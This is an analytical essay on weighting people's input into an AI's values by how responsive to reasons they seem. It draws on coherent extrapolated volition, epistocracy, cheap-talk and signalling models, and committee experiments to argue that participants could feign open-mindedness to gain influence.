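# Feigned open-mindedness when responsiveness to reasons earns influence over an AI's values

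## Giving more weight to people who respond to reasons

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the right goals, and part of it asks whose goals those should be. A widely used AI will affect many people, who disagree about what is good. One answer is to collect values from many people and combine them into a single result for the AI to act on. The simplest method counts everyone equally. Another method, called reasons-weighted aggregation, gives more influence to people who are reasons-responsive, meaning that they change their views when, and only when, they meet good reasons to do so. The rationale is that such people's values are more likely to have survived some testing.

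The method needs an evaluator, which could be a person, an institution or an AI, to judge how responsive each participant is to reasons. The evaluator gives each participant a weight, meaning a share of influence over the result. It has to base this judgment on displays such as conceding a point, announcing a change of mind or restating an opponent's case fairly. Once these displays earn weight, anyone who wants influence has a reason to produce them. A strategic participant concedes a point to gain influence, not because the argument was good, and would keep the same values whatever the argument had been. It is unclear whether any observable behaviour distinguishes this participant from a sincere one.

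### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for building an AI on everyone's improved values is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Its goal for a future superintelligence is to act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wanted to be, and had grown up together. Knowing more covers factual mistakes. If a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is A and his volition is B. Thinking faster covers cases where Fred would have found a simpler plan with another week's thought. Becoming the person he wished to be covers desires he disowns. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating, the extrapolated Fred does not want Steve dead. Growing up together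 means that the AI models people influencing one another rather than reasoning alone.

In this scheme, the AI works out what each person, stubborn or not, would think after encountering the relevant facts and arguments, so nobody has to show openness beforehand.

Yudkowsky's essay does give less weight to some wishes, including "muddled" ones, which contradict themselves. One of his examples is close to the subject of this report. Fred believes a diamond is in box A and refuses to consider that it might be in box B. He also refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. A strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%. But "more settled philosophy" also strengthens a wish, so conviction can add weight as readily as openness can. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky demotes these rules to auxiliary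 ones that the AI's starting design might not include.

According to the essay, everyone's values should count equally, including the programmers', and the design should avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions. Weighting people by their responsiveness to reasons brings back such a motive, because they can compete for higher scores.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, starts by giving every living person equal weight. It then considers the possibility that 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would happily own artificial minds as slaves. To guard against this, it suggests giving extrapolated versions of the people who contributed to the project a yes-or-no vote on the result for humanity as a whole. If they reject it, the AI would run the extrapolation again, leaving out the parts of people that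 would ignore everyone else's wishes if they held unchecked power.

That second run weights people by character and gives zero weight to those with one disposition. It avoids the problem of pretence by using simulated people. The AI reads the disposition directly from its model of the person, whereas a human evaluator would have to infer it from conduct. If a simulated person worries about the contributors' vote, the procedure deletes the worry so that the check cannot change what the person wants. An AI that could model living people this well might entirely ignore how they present themselves, but an ordinary evaluator faces participants who know that someone is scoring them.

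A reader's comment on the Arbital page doubts that equal weights are the obvious choice to settle on. A rich person could propose weights based on current influence, an old-fashioned person could include everyone who has ever lived, and a person with many children could count future generations. The commenter adds that equal weights would take much influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, which is an odd way to prevent conflict. Responsiveness to reasons is another possible basis for the weights. It sounds fairer than wealth, but people can fake it much more easily.

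### Competent judges and extra votes

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether a reasonable procedure could settle conflicts between people's interests, and whether rational inquiry could establish that it was reasonable. His answer drew on the verdicts of "competent moral judges". Such a judge may already hold an opinion but is always willing to reconsider it when discussion brings up further evidence and reasons. The judge also tries to recognize and allow for his or her own prejudices, and has a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. Rawls also required that the judge not stand to gain personally from the judgment. Reasons-weighted aggregation also looks for willingness to reconsider, but it drops the requirement about personal gain, because the people it favors gain influence over an AI's values.

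Voting supplies the other precedent. John Stuart Mill proposed in the nineteenth century that every eligible citizen should have a vote and that citizens with superior education or occupations should have several. Epistocracy is the modern name for systems that distribute political power by people's ability to make good political decisions. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, defends Mill's scheme with a result from decision theory. Suppose that one of two options is correct, that everyone wants the correct one, and that voters make their mistakes independently. If voter *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of being right, the best possible rule gives that voter a weight proportional to the log-odds

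$$\log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and then goes with the heavier side.

In the illustration, a patient chooses between two treatments on the advice of four interns, who are each right 60% of the time, and a specialist, who is right 75% of the time. If each doctor gets one vote, the patient has a 73.4% chance of choosing correctly. Following the specialist alone gives 75%. The log-odds rule gives the specialist about 2.7 times an intern's weight, so the specialist prevails unless all four interns disagree with her. This raises the chance to 76.3%, about three percentage points higher than with equal votes.

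The formula also turns small errors in estimating high competence into large errors in weight. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, while one who is right 99% of the time gets 4.6. In a simulation of seven voters over eleven elections, Mulligan estimated each voter's competence from the voting record alone. The method starts with a guess at each voter's competence, uses those guesses to work out which option was probably right in each election, re-estimates the voters, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It put the best voter at 0.99 when the true figure was 0.90, which more than doubled that voter's weight. The weighted votes still picked the right option in all eleven elections. A participant who could deliberately raise their own estimate could gain a lot of weight under this formula, though the manipulation Mulligan discusses is someone hacking the voter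 database.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to values. Mulligan distinguishes problems with a correct answer from problems of social choice, in which people want different things and there is no independent standard of correctness. Settling an AI's values seems to be at least partly a problem of social choice. Unless some values are better supported by reasons than others, *p<sub>i</sub>* has no meaning and the theorem does not help.

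Critics of epistocracy object instead that knowledgeable people can have poor judgement. In experiments by Milton Lodge and Charles Taber, people who scored well on a test of political knowledge spent more effort than others on attacking arguments they disliked and more readily sought out arguments they already agreed with. An epistocracy might therefore give extra power to the most partisan citizens. *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* disputes how much the experiments show, then suggests giving the extra votes to citizens who are both well informed and willing to update on evidence, which comes close to reasons-weighted aggregation. Tests could measure whether people resist being swayed by their prior opinions, whether they accept evidence against their own side, and whether they can state the strongest case for a view they oppose.

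The essay names two obstacles, precision and cost. General tests of reasoning are cheap, but they may not track political open-mindedness and may even correlate negatively with it. Direct tests are more accurate but too expensive for a whole electorate, so the essay recommends them only for small bodies, such as a council with power to veto laws. A further obstacle is that citizens who know what the test is for could feign open-mindedness to gain votes. The experiments behind these measures gave out no votes, so their subjects had no political influence to gain by seeming fair to the other side.

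### The trait and the few points of it that show

Such a test would have to measure a pattern across possible situations, which is how the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza treat responsiveness to reasons in their work on moral responsibility. On their account, whether a person's action came from a responsive process depends on what that process would have done had the reasons been different. The process must be able to recognise a suitable range of reasons for acting otherwise, and in at least some possible case it must act on one. The definition used above applies this idea to views instead of actions and is somewhat stricter. It requires that the person would change their view if given good reasons and would keep it otherwise.

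An evaluator sees only how a person responds in situations that actually arise. Suppose twenty arguments bear on a question, and each would either move the person or leave them where they are. There are then 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible patterns of response. After the evaluator has watched the person respond to three of the arguments, 131,072 patterns still fit. Most of these are too implausible to matter, but "moves for good arguments" and "moves for arguments the evaluator seems to like" are both plausible. The evaluator can't tell these two apart unless the three arguments included a good one the evaluator disliked or a bad one the evaluator liked.

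Open-mindedness is a narrower idea than responsiveness. *Being Open-Minded about Open-Mindedness* (Khorasanee, 2024) breaks it into three steps. An open-minded person does not screen out claims because of their conclusion or source, weighs the merits of each claim impartially, and then updates accordingly. All of the weighing and much of the screening happen inside the person's head.

One of the examples shows how hard it is to tell from the outside whether someone is closed-minded. Someone has promised to research a hiking holiday for a group of friends. In one version, they have fallen in love with a pretty route and avoid reading its bad reviews. In another, the website's settings accidentally hide the harshest reviews. The same reviews go unread and the decision is equally ill-informed, but only the first version is a case of closed-mindedness, because only in that one did the person's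 own attitude keep them from reading the reviews.

Several other traits can be mistaken for open-mindedness. A gullible person is persuaded by bad arguments as well as good ones, which Khorasanee calls credulity and treats as a bias in favour of claims. An indifferent person gives way because the answer doesn't matter to them, and may not have weighed the arguments. Curiosity is also distinct from open-mindedness, since someone can treat every claim they encounter fairly without looking for more.

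Low confidence is perhaps the easiest trait to mistake for openness. Suppose two people treat evidence in exactly the same way, but one is 95% sure of a claim and the other is 50% sure. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the first person's confidence drops to about 86% and the second's to 25%. The second person appears to have changed their mind almost three times as much, even though both are equally responsive to evidence.

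Some people are right not to change their minds. *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* points out that nobody should want citizens to abandon true beliefs, or to change their views when the contrary evidence is weak or misleading. Khorasanee goes further, holding that closed-mindedness itself can be justified. A Democratic senator who declines to read a report praising Donald Trump is closed-minded by the three-step definition, but may have good reasons, such as a lack of time or a risk of being misled.

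An evaluator who simply counts changes of mind will give participants who heard only bad arguments a low score for rejecting them and a high score for accepting them. To score a refusal properly, the evaluator has to know whether the argument should have persuaded the participant. People often disagree about that on contested moral questions, so the evaluator's own opinions can affect how much weight each participant gets.

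### The weighting rule

The simplest version of the method is a weighted average. Let *v<sub>i</sub>* be the position of person *i* on some question, written as a number, and let *w<sub>i</sub>* be that person's weight before scaling. The combined value is

$$V = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = f(\hat r_i), \qquad \hat r_i = g(d_i)$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* stands for the person's displays, *g* is how the evaluator turns those displays into an estimate of responsiveness, *r̂<sub>i</sub>*, and *f* is a function that rises with the estimate. Each person's share of influence is *w<sub>i</sub>* divided by the sum of all the weights. The person's real responsiveness, *r<sub>i</sub>*, is not in the rule, so it can affect the outcome only by affecting the displays. Some displays take no effort and may reveal nothing about it.

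Suppose that ten people rate, from 0 to 100, how far an AI should put a user's freedom ahead of the user's safety. Eight answer 40 and two answer 90. With equal weights, the average is 50. If the two who answered 90 can get themselves a weight of 3 each while the others stay at 1, the average rises to 860/14, or about 61. The AI's values would then change even though no argument had changed anyone's values.

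The formula also shows who gains most. A small increase in person *i*'s weight changes the result at the rate

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial w_i} = \frac{v_i - V}{\sum_j w_j}$$

so the benefit grows with the person's distance from the combined result. Someone whose values already match the outcome gains nothing from extra weight. Someone far out gains the most, and so has the strongest motive to look open-minded. The total weight in the denominator pulls the other way: among a million participants, one person's better score hardly matters, and the motive is serious mainly for organised groups that can coach many people at once.

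### What people have built so far

None of the works described here reports a system in use that weights people by their responsiveness to reasons, though one may exist elsewhere. The United Kingdom, New Zealand and Ireland have used some form of plural voting, but *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* notes that these systems differed from the schemes epistocrats now defend, and even more from schemes that test people's rationality.

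The nearest practical work is the moral graph, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested on 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three awkward requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone opened with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", it would ask about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to at the time. The interview ended in a "values card", a short list of those things. GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a person moves from one card's value to another's, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from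 the first value to the second, which produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm first used on web links, so that if B is judged wiser than A and C wiser than B, the support for B also helps C.

The graph ranks values and gives all participants equal weight. Klingefjord and colleagues reject weighting people by prior credentials because that prevents new expertise from emerging, and they report one case in which expertise emerged without such weighting. Women who had considered an abortion expressed "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value. It rose in the PageRank order as more participants' judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is one value on one question, but it suggests that a process can identify good judgement without anyone first deciding who has it.

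The moral graph removes the motive to feign openness, because nobody earns extra influence by looking open-minded. Participants can still have a motive to misreport, since someone who wants a value to win can call it the wiser one in every story. Klingefjord and colleagues claim robustness only against well-meaning participants, such as people repeating a slogan they have not thought much about, and leave malicious ones to other measures. When they asked participants whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, people whose first messages looked ideological agreed as readily as the rest, but liars would have agreed too, so this result does not show robustness against malicious participants.

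Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), a large team that includes the three inventors of the moral graph, argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems and the institutions around them need to be aligned together. They warn against collecting values as free text. When any statement can enter the pool, people contribute slogans like "Family Values", which may express a considered position or only show membership of a political tribe. The AI's goals also become open to lobbying and to signalling, where people say things to show something about themselves. The team proposes restricting what can count as a value, for example by admitting a new value only if it demonstrably improves on an old one.

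A required structure of this kind should work better against slogans than against pretenders, because anyone who learns the format can fill it in for a value they do not hold. In a passage about AI agents that negotiate with one another, Edelman and colleagues leave for future research the question of how to prevent manipulation by agents "who falsely claim principled commitments".

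## When showing openness costs nothing

Saying "You've convinced me" takes a second, and nobody can look inside the speaker to check whether it's true. Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it requires no sacrifice and the listener can't verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative. For example, a friend who phones to say which café she is in could easily lie, but she has no reason to because she wants you to find her.

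In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a receiver can learn from a sender who wants a somewhat different outcome. The sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. In the textbook case, the fact is a number *t*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal *t*, the sender wants it to equal *t* + *b*, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal.

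If *b* = 0.1 and the receiver believed exact reports, a sender who saw 0.3 would report 0.4. The receiver would expect this, so exact reports can't work, but a vaguer report can. Suppose the sender says only "low", for numbers below 0.3, or "high", for the rest. The receiver's best reply is the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender who saw exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both replies. Senders who saw less than 0.3 prefer the reply to "low" and senders who saw more prefer the reply to "high", so nobody gains by lying.

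For other values of *b*, the cutoff *t*<sub>1</sub> between "low" and "high" again has to leave the sender midway between the two replies:

$$t_1 + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_1}{2} + \frac{1+t_1}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_1 = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

The cutoff reaches zero at *b* = 0.25, and the receiver learns nothing at that value or above. At *b* = 0.05, three ranges are possible instead of two. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium, where each side does its best given what the other does, sorts the facts into ranges like this, and that the receiver learns more in the best equilibrium as the two sides' wishes get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof and repaired it. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, which Sobel (2007) defines in *Signaling Games* as one where the sender's words have nothing to do with the facts and the receiver ignores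 them.

Someone who wants weight in an AI's values is harder to believe than this sender. A sender who saw 0.1 did not want the action 0.65, so what they saw gave them some reason to be honest. But a strategic participant wants a weight of 3 rather than 1, and a sincere one usually does too. If one free message earned more weight than another, everyone who wanted weight would send it, including the people it was supposed to screen out, and the evaluator would learn nothing from it. So all the messages that people actually send must earn the same weight. If weight rises with the evaluator's estimate of responsiveness, those messages must also leave that estimate unchanged.

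*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) covers senders like this, whose aim is the same whatever the truth is. When the receiver has only two possible actions, such as giving weight 1 or weight 3, no message that anyone can send without effort or penalty can improve the sender's prospects. A little information may still reach the receiver, but never enough to win the sender the higher weight. A display that was harder for pretenders than for sincere people might do better.

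### A hundred participants

Suppose 60 of 100 participants are sincere and 40 are strategic. Everyone starts with one unit of weight, and anyone who displays openness gets three.

| Who makes the display | Units held by sincere participants | All units | Sincere share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Only the sincere | 180 | 220 | 82% |
| Everyone | 180 | 300 | 60% |
| 40 of the sincere, all of the strategic | 140 | 260 | 54% |

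The evaluator hopes for the 82% outcome. If everyone makes the display (pooling), the weights have the same effect as equal weights. In the last row, 20 sincere people are too blunt to make the display, and the scheme leaves sincere participants with less influence than they would have without it.

Some of those 20 may seem blunt only because they heard no argument worth conceding to, whereas a strategic participant can concede to whatever argument is available.

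If a fraction *a* of the sincere and a fraction *c* of the strategic make the display, the sincere share is

$$\frac{60(1+2a)}{60(1+2a)+40(1+2c)}$$

which is above 60% only when *a* is greater than *c*. In other words, the scheme helps only if sincere people display openness more often than pretenders do. Raising the reward doesn't change this condition, and it makes a bad case worse: if a display were worth 10 units instead of 3, the sincere share in the last row would drop to 51%.

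An evaluator who knew these numbers would notice that only half of the 80 people displaying openness are sincere, while all 20 of the blunt ones are, so it would make sense to favour bluntness. Some of the strategic participants would then turn blunt. If the sincere people didn't change their behaviour, the split would settle with about 27 of the 40 strategic participants displaying openness and 13 being blunt. Both groups would then be 60% sincere, the same share as among all the participants, so displays of openness would no longer help the evaluator tell who is sincere.

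### Exceptions that might apply

The senders in Crawford and Sobel's model convey information because they share part of the receiver's aim. Some participants surely do want the AI to end up with good values more than they want their own values to win, and one of them might honestly say that other people listen better. But the evaluator needs to tell these participants apart from strategic ones, and words alone could do that only if strategic participants preferred a low weight on their own values. The only ones with no reason to object to a low weight are those whose values are already close to the combined result, and the evaluator doesn't need to worry about them.

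A second way out is to make people choose between claims. The slides for the talk *Comparative Cheap Talk* give the example of a professor who says that all of their students will win Nobel prizes. Nobody believes this, but people might believe a professor who says that one student is better than another, since praising the first means ranking the second lower. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that an expert can always make some credible comparisons, even if what the expert wants doesn't depend on the facts.

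An evaluator could make claims of openness involve a tradeoff by giving each participant a fixed amount of weight to spread over several topics and asking where they are most open to argument. Someone who claims to be movable on animal welfare would then have to accept less say on free speech. This might produce some honest answers, but they would only show which topics a person is *more* open on, and a person who is open on none of them can still rank them. A participant who cares about only one topic would also name that one.

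Comparisons can be skewed too. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) studied an adviser who mostly shares the decision-maker's aims but does not value the option of rejecting every project. For some values of that option to the decision-maker, the adviser leans towards projects that look better on the surface, even when both would be better off with another. Participants might similarly claim to be open on whichever topic makes the claim most believable.

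The outlook seems better when listeners can test what they hear. *Deliberation as Self-Discovery and Institutions for Political Speech* (Hafer and Landa, 2007) models people who have not worked out everything that follows from their own beliefs. An argument convinces them when they see that their beliefs already imply its conclusion. Their trust in the speaker doesn't matter, so even a cynic can persuade them with a good argument.

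This could well hold for arguments *about* values, but not for "your argument changed my mind", which is a claim about the speaker. The evaluator can check whether a participant's explanation for giving up a position makes sense, but a pretender can supply a sensible explanation too. The natural way to use testable arguments is to credit the argument without changing the speaker's weight, which is close to how the moral graph works.

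Even then, people may not want to argue. Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008), in *Rules of Debate*, modelled two debaters who can each either give the argument they find convincing or say something empty, such as "this is a great country". A listener who finds the argument convincing adopts the speaker's side. One who doesn't may conclude that the other side is right, with a probability that varies between versions of the model. When that probability is high, debaters have a reason not to argue under every debate rule the researchers considered. When it is lower, some rules encourage full argument and others encourage very little. Subjects in a laboratory experiment with four versions of the debate behaved broadly as the model predicts. So an evaluator who counts only good arguments might hear fewer arguments.

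### Talking before a vote

Jury models are closer to the case where participants discuss a question and then have their views combined. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, consider three jurors, each with one private clue about whether a defendant is guilty, which is right with probability *p*. Cautious jurors want to convict only if all three clues point to guilt, while stern jurors want to convict if at least one does. The jurors announce their clues in a non-binding straw poll and then vote.

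If the verdict has to be unanimous, a stern juror whose clue points to innocence can help herself by lying about it, at no risk. Her announcement can change the outcome only if the other two have both announced guilt and at least one of them is cautious. In that case there are two clues of guilt, so she wants a conviction, and she can get it by lying. If she turns out not to want a conviction, she can veto it in the real vote.

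Under majority rule, with nobody sure who is stern and who is cautious, lying becomes risky. It pays if the other two are cautious and both have clues of guilt. But if the other two are stern and both have clues of innocence, her lie persuades them to convict someone whom all three would have wanted to acquit. If *q* is the chance that any other juror is cautious, she does best to tell the truth when

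$$\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^2 \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{p^3+(1-p)^3}$$

With *q* at one half, this holds however weak the clues are. With *q* at 0.7, the clues have to be right at least 86% of the time for it to hold. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that asking people to declare their biases before a discussion discourages honest sharing of information, because jurors' honesty depends on not knowing who their allies are. An evaluator who published everyone's values before the discussion would have the same problem.

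The stern juror is honest because a lie might mislead her own side. A strategic participant who concedes publicly runs a similar risk, since allies who hear the concession might give up the position. There is no such risk in a private interview with the evaluator. The bigger difference is that the jurors all want a verdict that is right by their own standards, and their messages are about the defendant. (Experts who speak partly to appear competent are an exception.) A strategic participant's message is about themselves, and they would want influence over the AI's values whether or not the message was true.

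A different voting rule may not fix this. In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) find that when jurors can discuss a case in any way they like before voting, every voting rule short of unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible. The jurors can agree on a verdict during the discussion and then all vote for it, so no single vote changes the result. Whether a juror reveals what they know depends on how the group will use the information, not on the number of votes needed to convict. The theorem concerns votes rather than weighted averages, but the same reasoning suggests that replacing the average with another formula won't make people honest as long as displays of openness still earn weight.

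### What people did in the laboratory

People lie less than these models predict. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, had subjects play Crawford and Sobel's game. As the theory predicts, senders revealed less as their interests moved away from the receivers', but they consistently revealed more than predicted.

Experiments with committees show the same thing. In a 2011 experiment, Goeree and Yariv let committees talk before voting and found that members shared their private information more truthfully than the theory predicted. In *Why Do Committees Work?* (2023), Breitmoser and Valasek added a selfish motive to that design. They put 186 people in Berlin into committees of three for 50 rounds, with new partners each round. The true colour was red or blue with equal probability, and each member saw a private signal that was right 60% of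 the time. Members then announced "red" or "blue" to one another and voted. In one version, each member earned 40 points if the committee chose the true colour, and another 10 for voting red, whatever the truth was. In the other, the amounts were 35 and 15. Half of the committees decided by majority and half needed unanimity.

Under majority rule with the 10-point bonus, the theory predicts that people who saw blue will announce red 56% of the time. They did so 16% of the time. With the 15-point bonus, the theory predicts babbling, where announcements are unrelated to the signals, and everyone voting red. But 79% of the people who saw red announced red, and 87% of those who saw blue announced blue. Across the four treatments, committees chose the colour that most of their signals pointed to between 67% and 78% of the time, against predictions of 50% to 64%. They did so about as often in the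 last 25 rounds as in the first 25.

If strategic participants were this honest, weighting would work quite well. The last row of the table has 20 blunt but sincere people. If 34 of the 40 strategic participants in that row refused to fake a display, roughly the rate at which the Berlin subjects refused to misreport a blue signal, the sincere share would be 73% instead of 54%. It would be enough for a little over a third of the strategic participants to refuse, since that would already put the sincere share above 60%.

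A cautious evaluator might not count on this, because the payoffs in the experiment were so small. One point was worth one euro cent. Given how the other subjects behaved, someone who saw blue could gain at most about 2 cents a round by announcing red. In two of the four treatments they would have lost money, though in one of those the loss was tiny. Over 50 rounds, the gain comes to around 50 cents for a subject who took home about €20. Hardly anyone would work out a lie for that, and lasting influence over a widely used AI is worth far more.

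Breitmoser and Valasek found that subjects' overconfidence in their own signals explains their honesty better than a dislike of lying does. Someone who merely disliked lying would announce their signal truthfully and then usually vote red for the bonus. Subjects instead tended to vote with the majority of signals, even when this cost them money. Their announcements made sense if they believed their own signal was right more than 90% of the time, when the true figure was 60%, because telling the others the truth would then look like the best way to earn the shared prize. Once the researchers allowed for this overconfidence, a dislike of lying added almost nothing to the explanation.

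This is a problem for the evaluator, because strategic participants lack the shared prize. Overconfidence might even push them the other way. A person who is far too sure of their own values will think the AI would be better with more of them, and may think a good result justifies faking a concession.

Some people probably do hate pretending and would refuse to do it even for a large prize. Even so, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* gives a model in which every sender incurs a penalty for lying, and their messages still only partly distinguish them, because those at the top all send the same one. An open process for setting an AI's values would also attract people with a cause to advance, unlike the Berlin subjects, who came to a laboratory to earn some money.

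## When showing openness is costly

If showing openness is easy, everyone who wants influence over the AI's values will do it. Making it harder might deter pretenders, but it will deter sincere participants just as much unless it is harder for the pretenders.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a costly display is informative. An employer can't tell before hiring how productive applicants are. Some would produce 1 unit of value and others 2, and the employer pays each person what it expects them to produce. Applicants can first get an education, which in this example teaches them nothing useful for the job. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

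Suppose the employer believes that people with at least *y*\* of education will produce 2 and that everyone else will produce 1. Education beyond *y*\*, or short of it, adds nothing to the wage, so applicants choose either *y*\* or none. Reaching *y*\* raises the wage by 1. The less productive applicants choose none if *y*\* is more than 1, and the more productive ones choose *y*\* if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's belief turns out to be true. At 1.5, for example, the education would cost the less productive applicants 1.5 and the more productive ones 0.75, for a gain of 1.

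So a test can reveal a trait without improving it. Requiring people to read a hundred pages by their opponents could identify the open-minded ones even if it made nobody more open-minded. But if education costs everyone the same, it can't show who is more productive. Applicants may still get it because the employer would assume that anyone without it was unproductive. Spence points out that a job requirement can persist in this way while serving no function.

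Even an informative test can be wasteful. Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 doesn't sort applicants any better, and it leaves the more productive ones worse off. If half the applicants are of each kind, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone 1.5. Under a requirement of *y*\*, the less productive get 1 and the more productive are left with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is also below 1.5, so both groups would prefer no test.

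In Spence's model, an employer learns how productive people are after hiring them and can correct a mistaken belief. An evaluator who weights people's values by how responsive to reasons they seem never gets comparable feedback on how responsive they really were, so a useless test could stay in use for a long time without anyone noticing.

### How much harder it has to be for pretenders

Spence's two groups gain equally from passing the test, but some participants want influence over an AI much more than others do. Let *B*<sub>sin</sub> and *B*<sub>str</sub> be what the extra weight is worth to a sincere and a strategic participant. The designer chooses a difficulty *e*, which costs them *k*<sub>sin</sub>*e* and *k*<sub>str</sub>*e*. The display separates the two types if it is worth the cost to the sincere and not to the strategic:

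$$k_{\text{sin}}\,e \le B_{\text{sin}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad k_{\text{str}}\,e > B_{\text{str}}$$

Some level of difficulty satisfies both conditions only if

$$\frac{k_{\text{str}}}{k_{\text{sin}}} > \frac{B_{\text{str}}}{B_{\text{sin}}}$$

If the display costs pretenders three times as much as it costs sincere participants, pretenders must want the weight less than three times as much as sincere participants do. The table shows the outcomes at that cost ratio when the weight is worth 10 to sincere participants.

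| Worth of the weight to strategic participants | Cost to the sincere that separates the types |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 3.33, up to 10 |
| 20 | above 6.67, up to 10 |
| 30 | none |
| 40 | none |

In the first row, a display that costs the sincere 4 and the strategic 12 would work, because the sincere would come out 6 ahead and the strategic would lose 2. In the last row, a display that would deter the strategic would have to cost the sincere more than 13.33, and they wouldn't make it for something worth 10.

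Offering less weight doesn't help. If halving the reward halves its value to everyone, it falls from 40 to 20 for the pretenders and from 10 to 5 for the sincere. Deterring the pretenders then means imposing a cost of more than 6.67 on the sincere, which is still more than the reward is worth to them.

When some levels of burden would separate sincere people from pretenders, the designer should choose one near the bottom of that range, since anything higher only makes things harder for sincere people. In *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, Clark and Fudenberg give a reason to expect that people in many signalling games will learn to reach the separating outcome that burdens senders least. But their senders have much more practice than their receivers, and here the receivers would probably have more.

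The benefit ratio could easily be large. Extra weight moves the result in proportion to a person's distance from the average. Among the ten people who rated freedom against safety, the eight who answered 40 were 10 points from the average, and the two who answered 90 were 40 points from it. If people value influence by how far it moves the result their way, the two at 90 want it four times as much as the others, and a threefold difference in the burden of showing openness won't stop them. If they care about the square of the distance, as the players in Crawford and Sobel's model do, they want it sixteen times as much. A sincere person at 90 wants influence just as much as a pretender at 90, so this is a problem mainly when the pretenders are the ones with unusual values.

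Some pretenders value influence more than others. Suppose there are again 60 sincere and 40 strategic participants, with a weight of three for those who make the display and one for those who don't. The display still costs sincere participants 4 and strategic participants 12. The higher weight is worth 40 to ten of the pretenders and 10 to everyone else, so only the sincere participants and those ten make the display. Sincere participants end up with 75% of the influence, which is less than the 82% the evaluator hoped for but more than the 60% they would have under equal weights. The test screens out the thirty pretenders who value influence least, cutting their share from 30% to 12.5%, but the other ten increase theirs from 10% to 12.5%.

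### Time and effort

The simplest burden an evaluator could impose is work, such as asking participants to spend ten hours on the other side's best arguments and then summarise them. A curious participant may enjoy part of this and a pretender may find it tedious, but the task is unlikely to be anywhere near three times as burdensome for the pretender.

Differences in burden unrelated to sincerity are probably larger. Ten hours are harder to spare for a nurse with small children than for a retired lawyer, who has also spent a career restating opponents' arguments. A lobby group can pay its members for their time, and AI has made written summaries much easier to produce. If the burden is about the same for sincere and insincere people, the requirement is useless in the way Spence described, and everyone puts in the hours because skipping them would look bad.

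The reading might still be worth requiring as education if it changed some people's views for good reasons. But the evaluator would have no grounds for giving extra weight to the people who completed it.

### Disapproval from one's own side

Someone who concedes a point to political opponents may lose standing among friends, and that loss can look like proof of sincerity. Mohamed Hussein and Christian Wheeler studied a mild version, the loss of standing that comes from merely listening to the other side. According to Columbia Business School, they ran seven main and nine supplementary studies with more than 9,000 respondents.

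Stafford describes the first study in *The costs of being open-minded*. American adults imagined talking to John, a member of their own party. Twitter had recommended that John follow a supporter of the other party, whose account caricatured that party. Participants saw the account, then read either that John had followed it because he wanted to engage with this perspective or that he had blocked it. Those who read that he had blocked it rated him as much more likable on seven-point scales.

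The effect shrank but persisted when the researchers made the account more realistic. They also found it when John chose whether to attend an opposing politician's rally or lecture, and on issues from immigration to military spending. Gelfand's *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* (2024) reports that in one of the studies, 55% to 60% of participants considered the account's owner immoral and thought badly of John for being receptive. Those who did not consider the owner immoral did not disapprove of John.

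The content of the opinions mattered less than who held them. When the same opposing view came from a member of John's own party, or from someone whose party was unknown, people admired him for listening. Personal details about the opponent, such as a fondness for hiking with a dog, reduced the disapproval. If the opponent was untypical of the other party, people could even approve. A Democrat who wants to look open-minded without annoying other Democrats can therefore simply make a show of listening to an untypical Republican, such as a Californian who loves R&B.

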